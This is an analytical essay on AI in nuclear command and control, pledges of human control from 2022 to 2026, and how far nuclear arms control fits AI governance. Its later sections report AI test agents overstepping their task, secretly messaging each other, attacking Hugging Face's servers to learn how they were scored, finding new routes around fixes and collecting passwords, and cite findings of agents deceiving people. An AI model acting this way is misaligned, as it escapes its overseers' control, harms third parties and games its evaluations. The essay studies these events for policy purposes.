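| Warning | Pick out missile launches in satellite and radar data | The system raises a false alarm, or an enemy feeds it corrupted data |
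| Advice | Summarise the situation and rank the leader's options | The leader trusts a confident but wrong answer |
| Communications | Route orders around damaged links and spot intruders | A fault or a cyberattack blocks, delays or alters an order |

Some armed forces have already started using AI in their nuclear operations. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a July speech to Nobel laureates, Daryl Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. The commander said in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. The remark does not specify whether the data include missile warnings. Kimball fears that the speed AI adds will weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as decisions.

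An error in the warning step is especially dangerous, because real attacks are so rare that even an excellent system would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 per cent a year, or about 1 in 36,500 on any given day. An AI system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, which is about once in 27 years. The chance of a correct alarm on a given day is 0.99 ÷ 36,500, or 0.0027 per cent, and the chance of a false one is 0.01 per cent. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack is therefore:

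0.0027 ÷ (0.0027 + 0.01) = 21 per cent

If a second, independent sensor also detects 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 100, the probability that an attack is real rises to about 96 per cent when both sensors report one. But if one AI program processes the data from both, a single mistake could make them appear to agree. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov could compare the satellite warning with ground radar, which showed nothing.

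AI might also prevent some false alarms. A program that recognised sunlight on clouds could have dismissed the one Petrov faced. However, its developers would have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train or test it on, so they would have to rely on simulations.

### Whether AI raises the risk of nuclear war

Slovic and Lin argue that today's AI systems could help start a nuclear war even if a human gives the order. Paul Slovic is a psychologist known for research on "psychic numbing", the tendency to feel less about each death as the number of deaths grows. A system that shows a leader columns of casualty estimates could plausibly worsen this numbing. Their other two concerns, faster escalation and too much information, reinforce each other, because a leader with more to read and less time has to depend on a summary by a person or a machine.

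The opposite view has a good statement in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The article responds to research such as a King's College London study in which language models, playing out international crises, resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. It dismisses such scenarios because no government is likely to give a machine that choice, for several reasons:

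- **Politics.** Leaders do not hand over the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch.
- **Military need.** Armed forces want AI for finding and hitting moving targets, thousands of times over. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance.
- **Reliability.** An enemy could try to fool the system by manipulating its data, and there has never been a nuclear war from which it could learn to fight one.
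- **Procurement.** A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none about nuclear decisions.

The procurement evidence is useful but limited, because the study covered only published requests and a government would probably keep its most sensitive nuclear projects secret. The political argument is stronger, because it is very hard to imagine a president or general secretary letting a computer launch missiles.

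But the argument does not address Slovic and Lin's concern, which is about human decisions. AI Frontiers' article says that leaders would not blindly follow AI advice that contradicted their own judgement. In a crisis, though, a leader's judgement depends on what the staff pass on, and AI may already have selected the reports the staff see. A leader who rejected every explicit AI recommendation could therefore still be badly misled.

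Both articles conclude that AI makes nuclear war more likely, though their titles suggest more disagreement. AI Frontiers' article gives different reasons: an arms race, deception and faster weapons. Countries that expect the leader in AI to win everything feel less secure the more they spend. Fake images have already fooled leaders of nuclear powers. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut the time for verifying an attack and choosing a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

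A country that can still retaliate after an attack has less need to decide within minutes whether to launch, so moving missiles out of an attacker's reach might improve safety as much as any rule about AI. An AI Frontiers article favors arms control on fast weapons over "purely symbolic measures" against AI launching missiles.

### The pledges of 2022 to 2024

The United States, Britain and France made the earliest joint pledge in 2022, in a paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. They described this as their existing policy.

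China took longer to persuade. In November 2023, just before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco, Patrick, Magnier and Wang, citing anonymous sources, reported in the South China Morning Post that the two presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. No pledge followed, and the presidents agreed only that their officials should hold talks on AI. Asia Times reported no sign that a joint declaration was near.

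Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (2024) reported that the two governments planned to compare their definitions of risk and safety and did not expect to issue a joint statement. That September, a summit in Seoul on military AI produced a "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. About 60 of the countries present adopted it. China did not sign, although the blueprint was not legally binding, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

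At their last meeting before Biden left office, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. It was the first time the two countries had agreed on this, and it followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear talks of any kind (Nover, 2024, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*).

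The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, whereas the earlier Western pledge of 2022 also covers actions that inform the decision, so it applies at least in part to warning and advice. A country could comply with the Lima statement while AI chose the targets, interpreted the radar and recommended a strike, provided a person approved it.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly took up the subject a year later in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that covers much more than the Lima statement. It "demands" human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies that rule out launch decisions by machines, and to explain voluntarily how they implement those policies. The dangers it names include shorter response times, intrusion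 by outsiders, and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine against. China did not vote against it, but *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (RSIS, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. The resolution uses the word "demands", but such resolutions are not binding.

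The United States, Britain and France thus voted against a text that quotes their own promises approvingly. The American explanation of a related vote suggests a reason. The Assembly's disarmament committee had also approved a broader resolution on military AI, by 166 votes to 5. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation feared "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. A government can sincerely want to keep humans in charge and still refuse to let other countries supervise how it does so.

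| Text | Who supported it | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pledge, 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 countries, without China or Russia | Actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
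| UN resolution, December 2025 | 118 countries, none of them a recognised nuclear-weapon state | The whole command, control and communications system |

The only text that both the United States and China have accepted is the narrowest one.

Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control of nuclear weapons. At a UN meeting on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, many participants insisted that humans must decide on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin's *AI for peace* (2026) describes a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons that more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed in Rome in July. At a conference on 4 December, the 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges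 nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### The talks before the Shenzhen summit

On 11 November 2026, eight days before the summit, the South China Morning Post reported that Russian, Chinese and American officials were negotiating a commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. Its sources, again anonymous, said the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons had largely dropped off the agenda, leaving subjects on which the three countries might agree, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026) adds that the officials discussed AI in key weapons systems and a joint statement against nuclear war. China reportedly saw progress on nuclear questions as a way to steady its relations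 with the United States.

AI was a convenient subject for China because a pledge about it would not affect the number of Chinese warheads. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China did not want it on the agenda, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026).

The declaration of 19 November included the statement against nuclear war, but the full text from Xinhua does not mention AI. The subjects that the Arms Control Association lists from the Chinese summary of the meeting and Putin's press conference include Ukraine and the Korean peninsula, but not AI. No separate text on AI seems to have followed by early December.

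The officials may have failed to agree, or the newspaper's sources may have exaggerated how far the talks had got. The leaders may also have left the matter for the promised dialogue on nuclear risks, where it would fit well. The omission may not mean much. In 2023 the newspaper also reported a pledge that did not appear at the summit, and Biden and Xi agreed on a version of it a year later.

### What a pledge of human control is worth

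After the 2023 summit, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quoted the view that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" not to let AI control nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' article likewise argues that Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have considered doing so, which would mean that the agreement required no concession from either government.

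Yet even this agreement took a year of diplomacy between Washington and Beijing, and Russia has not joined. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes these governments will soon accept limits that require them to give something up. But the effort gave American and Chinese officials some practice in discussing AI and nuclear weapons together, and weak agreements have often led to stronger ones.

Nobody can verify a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but checking this pledge would require a foreign inspector to examine the software and procedures of a nuclear command centre, which states guard closely. Even complete access might not show whether humans control the decision in practice. If an officer has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation, a human is formally in control, but the recommendation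 largely determines the decision. Other states might discover a violation only after a launch.

A better agreement could cover the steps before a launch decision. Governments could promise, for example, to keep at least two warning systems that share no software, and to give the leader the evidence behind any AI assessment. They still could not check each other's compliance, but each would have its own reason to comply, since a false alarm endangers the country that receives it. In January, the Bulletin's Science and Security Board asked for talks on guidelines roughly like these.

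None of these promises would restrict AI development. A country could keep them all while training models of any size and publishing the weights. The pledge deals with one route to catastrophe, an AI error in nuclear command, but not with terrorists who use AI or a system that escapes human control.

The Lima pledge might not prevent a nuclear crisis that AI caused from outside the chain of command. In September 2026, a group of American and Chinese security experts, whose dialogue helps inform official talks, urged both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. Leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Even if both governments kept the pledge, they would still need a fast and credible way to tell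 each other that the interference was not deliberate.

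## Where AI and nuclear weapons are alike and where they differ

AI and nuclear technology both have civil and military uses, matter in the rivalry between great powers, and could cause enormous harm. The most important difference is that, unlike a warhead, an AI system may do things nobody asked it to do, a problem arms control was not designed for. In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into another company's servers. Critics of the comparison also point to AI's civil uses, the private companies that build it, the lack of a disaster like Hiroshima, and the speed of change. These obstacles make nuclear controls harder to copy, but the events of 2026 suggest that governments can overcome some of them.

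### What researchers use the comparison for

Hatz's 2025 review covers 43 scholarly works that are mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear field. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works in English that combined AI with nuclear terms such as "nonproliferation" or "IAEA", then followed up their references. Hatz excluded works that discussed the AI-nuclear comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

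The works deal with four areas:

| Area | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Soviet spies got through the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, so a leading AI developer should not count on secrecy to give it time for safety work at the end. |
| International security and strategy | In a race, spending more on safety can raise the risk, because developers then release less mature systems sooner. |
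| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, and software is harder to monitor than uranium. |
| Safety rules within a country | Developers should have to show in advance that certain risks are below a set level, as nuclear plant operators do. |

Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike. It provides concepts, such as the theory of deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted for AI, and warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. It also makes bold options easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered handing the atomic bomb to an international authority.

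This defence shows only that researchers find the comparison useful, not that it leads them to good policies. The selection favours researchers who find it useful, because the 43 exclude critics who rejected the comparison without studying a nuclear case or who recommended nothing. The selection also leaves out anyone who wrote only in Chinese, although China would have to accept any serious agreement.

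The warnings depend more than Hatz allows on AI and nuclear weapons being alike. The Baruch Plan is a warning against locking in one country's lead only if China would react to such an offer roughly as the Soviet Union did. When a lesson comes from a difference between the two technologies, the nuclear case may add very little. Anyone who knows that people can copy a model's weights can see why inspectors could not put them under seal, even without studying how the IAEA seals plutonium.

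Borrowed concepts can also do harm. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, but political leaders often describe it as one. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such talk intensifies the competition and could encourage unsafe practices. Hatz also acknowledges that AI develops so fast that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

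The argument that AI and nuclear weapons are alike rests mostly on the size of the possible harm, because nuclear weapons are the best-known earlier technology that could cause a global catastrophe. Klyman and Piliero add that both could lead to war through miscalculation and that third parties could acquire either. These are good reasons to worry about both, but whether the same controls would work depends more on who owns the technology, what people use it for and how it behaves.

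### A technology with many civil uses

In AI Frontiers, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue that AI is not a weapon. They accept that it might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but say that more physics PhDs might too, and governments don't regulate advanced degrees as they regulate weapons. This comparison holds as long as a model gives only the kind of help an educated person could. But training a physicist takes years, while anyone with a model's weights can copy them in hours or less.

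The usual reply is that controls need only cover the most capable models. The US government tested this idea on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic therefore switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards against misuse.

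Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" because of what it considered a narrow flaw. Nuclear inspectors rarely cause this kind of disruption, since hardly anyone notices when they seal a container of plutonium. However, Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so the government restricted the most advanced ones without stopping most uses of AI. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

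The civil benefits also affect what other countries would accept. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large AI models and 91 per cent of venture capital investment in the industry. It argues that most developing countries are outside AI development altogether. Their governments have more reason to ask for access than for limits. An AI agreement would have to offer them far more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of civil nuclear technology.

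### Private companies instead of governments

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have kept them under tight control ever since, whereas companies do most AI development. Klyman and Piliero cite a count showing that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that companies competing for the lead may give too little weight to national interests. McNamara adds that a government may hesitate to impose strict regulations on these companies because it wants their help to stay ahead of its rivals.

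In early June 2026 this looked like a serious obstacle. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described one AI race between companies and another between superpowers, neither of which was "in any meaningful sense regulated". Ten days later the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls for this purpose. The government also asked OpenAI to offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners, according to DW.

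An executive order that month directed officials to design a framework under which companies would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The framework is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary "in name only". So private ownership does not stop a determined government from controlling what a company releases.

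It does leave the government short of knowledge. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that officials had described their evidence only verbally, and that other public models could do the same things. The company had an obvious interest in making the order look unjustified, but outsiders cannot easily check its claims because the government has not published its framework. An order to switch off a model also works only while the company runs the model on its own servers, so such an order could not recall an open-weight model.

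Nuclear power is a better precedent here than nuclear weapons, because private companies run many power stations under government supervision. Some of the works in Hatz's review propose copying its liability rules for AI. These rules often make a plant's operator responsible for an accident, cap what it has to pay and require insurance. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it does so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

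Treaties can also cover private companies. Klyman and Piliero point out that the Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would let other governments deal with the US or Chinese government instead of dozens of firms.

### No event like Hiroshima

Kahn and Horowitz argue that the bomb's use in war created a unique global consensus about its danger, and that nuclear controls relied on this consensus. AI has had no such event. Some people fear mass unemployment or disinformation more than extinction, and others think all talk of extinction is a distraction.

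The history of nuclear weapons after 1945 makes this difference look smaller, because shared fear, though perhaps necessary for arms control, was not enough on its own. Almost everyone knew what had happened at Hiroshima, but the Baruch Plan still failed within a year and a half. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bombing, and the first limits on strategic weapons came four years after that.

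The closest thing so far to a shared alarm about AI came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether it would finally lead to safety regulation. But Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the attack was new, although its author sensed a change in the mood of AI policy.

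In China, a commentary on Qiushi's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), compared the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers. It quoted scientists who fear losing control of AI and one who thinks that fear is exaggerated, then attributed the attack on Hugging Face to the American preference for leaving AI to the market. Hiroshima did not end political rivalry either, but nobody could dispute how many people a bomb could kill. The attack on Hugging Face killed no one, so people could interpret it to fit what they already believed.

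Chinese official publications have nevertheless become more explicit about the danger. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) argued that it was better to slow down than to risk something irreversible. The Qiushi essay of November went further, warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that AI could develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

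American and Chinese specialists' views also seem to be converging. A contributor to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, published by CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that many experts from both countries have similar concerns. Their discussions cover loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks.

The Qiushi essay is a notable statement in an authoritative journal, but it is not a negotiating position. Only one sentence of the long text warns about human survival, and the essay also criticises export controls and small clubs of rich countries. A companion article on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Official Chinese sources now describe the danger in terms that many American researchers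 would recognise, but neither government has made limits on frontier models a priority.

### Change that is faster than diplomacy

AI may change a great deal before negotiators can finish an agreement. Fujimoto and Benz, again following Kissinger and Allison, contrast this with nuclear weapons, which developed over decades. The Qiushi essay also says that talks on a single global technical standard often take years, so the technology being regulated is always changing.

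New START took about a year to negotiate and another ten months to enter into force. If costs fall 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, they would fall 169-fold (13 × 13) in two years, so something that cost $1 million when such talks began would cost about $6,000 by the time the treaty took effect. Training costs may fall more slowly, but a fixed limit could still be badly out of date by then.

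Nuclear technology also changed quickly at first. Within 12 years of Hiroshima, both superpowers had hydrogen bombs and the Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile. The main arms-control limits came later, when the basic weapons were familiar. That is not very reassuring for AI, because nobody knows whether its development will slow down before the systems become dangerous.

Rules about behaviour may last longer than limits on technology. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which covers, among other things, how close their warships may come to each other. The agreement didn't need rewriting whenever one navy bought better ships. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing its requirement to warn the other side of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could notify each other of serious AI incidents or the start of a large training run.

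A national government can act much faster than a group of negotiators. Anthropic received the American order at 5.21 in the afternoon and announced the same day that it was withdrawing its models. But governments can react quickly only to something they know about, and in July even OpenAI, the developer, was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was, and the company connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face only on 20 July. A duty to report incidents would be of limited use if companies took weeks to recognise them.

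### Systems that act without orders

Nuclear arms control assumes that the danger comes from people. Safeguards and deterrence are both aimed at governments, so neither suits an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes.

The July attack is the clearest example so far. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI testing organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks, and their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway.

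OpenAI describes such behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed", but people created the conditions for it by choosing the tasks, lowering the safeguards and leaving weaknesses in the company's systems. In that sense the attack was an accident, as can happen with nuclear weapons and power stations. Unlike a faulty reactor, however, the agents looked for another route when one was blocked. Within hours of OpenAI repairing the system the agents had been using to communicate, they found a new way to use it.

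This is strong evidence that AI agents can do serious things nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that they will try to take control from humans. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), published before the attack, found that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. The July agents were mostly trying to pass a test. However, OpenAI reports that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the whole group. People who fear a loss of control expect such behaviour, because access and resources help with almost any goal.

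An arms control inspector at OpenAI that week could have counted every chip and found nothing wrong. Deterrence would not have helped directly either, because no one at the company had decided to attack Hugging Face. Reactor safety is again a closer model than missile treaties. Reactor engineers assume that parts will fail without anyone intending it, and build several independent barriers so that one failure does not release radiation. OpenAI responded similarly to the attack, with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' thinking.

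Reactor safety also has limits as a model for AI. An engineer can calculate how much pressure a containment building must withstand, but a barrier around AI agents has to hold against systems that look for weaknesses and pass on what they find.

### Other models that fit better in places

Klyman and Piliero mention researchers at Cambridge who listed 55 analogies for AI. Three of the most common alternatives to the nuclear model each suit a particular problem better:

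| Model | What it fits better | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Learning from accidents with products that private companies make | Countries follow the rules largely so that their aircraft can land abroad |
| Biological weapons and research | Dangerous work that looks like ordinary science and needs little space | The treaty has no inspectors |
| Climate science panels | Agreeing on the evidence before a disaster | Reports take years and bind nobody |

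Aviation is the most useful of these after the events of July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Air accident investigators can usually demand evidence by law, whereas METR's team worked at OpenAI for six days at the company's invitation, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR was satisfied that the report disclosed any important removals, but another company might refuse to let investigators in.

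The rules for dangerous biological research are a better guide for checking AI models before release. Klyman and Piliero propose that companies carry out risk assessments in secure facilities, as scientists do before experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier. Checks could be stricter for more dangerous work, which avoids treating every AI developer like a weapons laboratory.

A scientific panel, such as the UN's new one on AI, could partly make up for the lack of an event like Hiroshima by giving governments a common account of the evidence. But the UN's climate panel usually takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment, and an AI panel working at that speed would describe systems no longer in use.

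### Whether to copy nuclear controls, adapt them or go further

Kahn and Horowitz conclude that the nuclear comparison does more harm than good, because working on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical solutions. They would rather strengthen the bodies that already regulate medicines, aircraft, bank loans and weapons. The companion article on Qiushi's website reaches a similar view for a different reason, arguing that AI is unlike any existing technology and that there is no mature experience to copy. Hatz's review does not really answer the point about wasted effort, since a comparison can supply interesting ideas and still distract governments from better ones.

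Regulating AI sector by sector makes sense for most products, but it would have done little about the July attack, which involved unreleased models in an internal test and fell outside sectors such as medicine, aviation and lending. Kahn and Horowitz also concede that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons, though in June 2025 they called the idea ambiguous and unproven. If they are wrong about that, their main argument against nuclear-style controls is much weaker.

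Others would copy some parts of nuclear arms control. McNamara wants to build a moral stigma against dangerous AI practices, like the taboo on using nuclear weapons, and to reduce risks through small reciprocal steps by each power. Fujimoto and Benz, who write about military AI, think it may be too early for an arms control treaty and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, meaning openness and cooperation without agreed limits. They still prefer nuclear precedents to others because these offer the longest record of hostile superpowers building arrangements they could verify.

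Rivals could also share safety technology. Klyman and Piliero describe how the United States shared the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. The former White House official Jason Matheny has called for an AI equivalent that a country would want its rivals to have. Hatz cites research suggesting that sharing gets harder as the technology becomes more complicated, because the two sides then have to work closely together and risk revealing secrets. A coded lock is fairly simple to explain, but explaining a method for keeping AI agents under control might reveal a good deal about how a company trains its models.

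This selective approach fits the evidence best, because the differences between AI and nuclear weapons affect some arms-control methods much more than others. However, its supporters tend to choose the methods that require the least of governments. Hotlines, norms and shared safety research would all be useful, but a country could accept all of them and still build superintelligence as fast as it could.

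A third group wants AI controlled more strictly than nuclear weapons ever were. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts in an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast that it makes sense to speak of controlling a superintelligence. If nobody can control one, no country can safely be allowed to build one. The world has so far survived nine countries having nuclear weapons, but a ban on superintelligence could allow no exceptions, because a single uncontrolled system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

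The conclusion follows if the premise is right, so the dispute is mainly about whether people will be able to control such systems. The July attack partly supports Bourgon's view, because OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, lost control of its agents for more than a week without realising it. But OpenAI was able to stop them once it noticed, and it had been running them with reduced safeguards. Anyone who shares Bourgon's view also has to explain how governments would agree to a stricter system than the nuclear one for a technology with far greater civil benefits. The Baruch Plan came closest to that kind of control, and governments never put it into practice.
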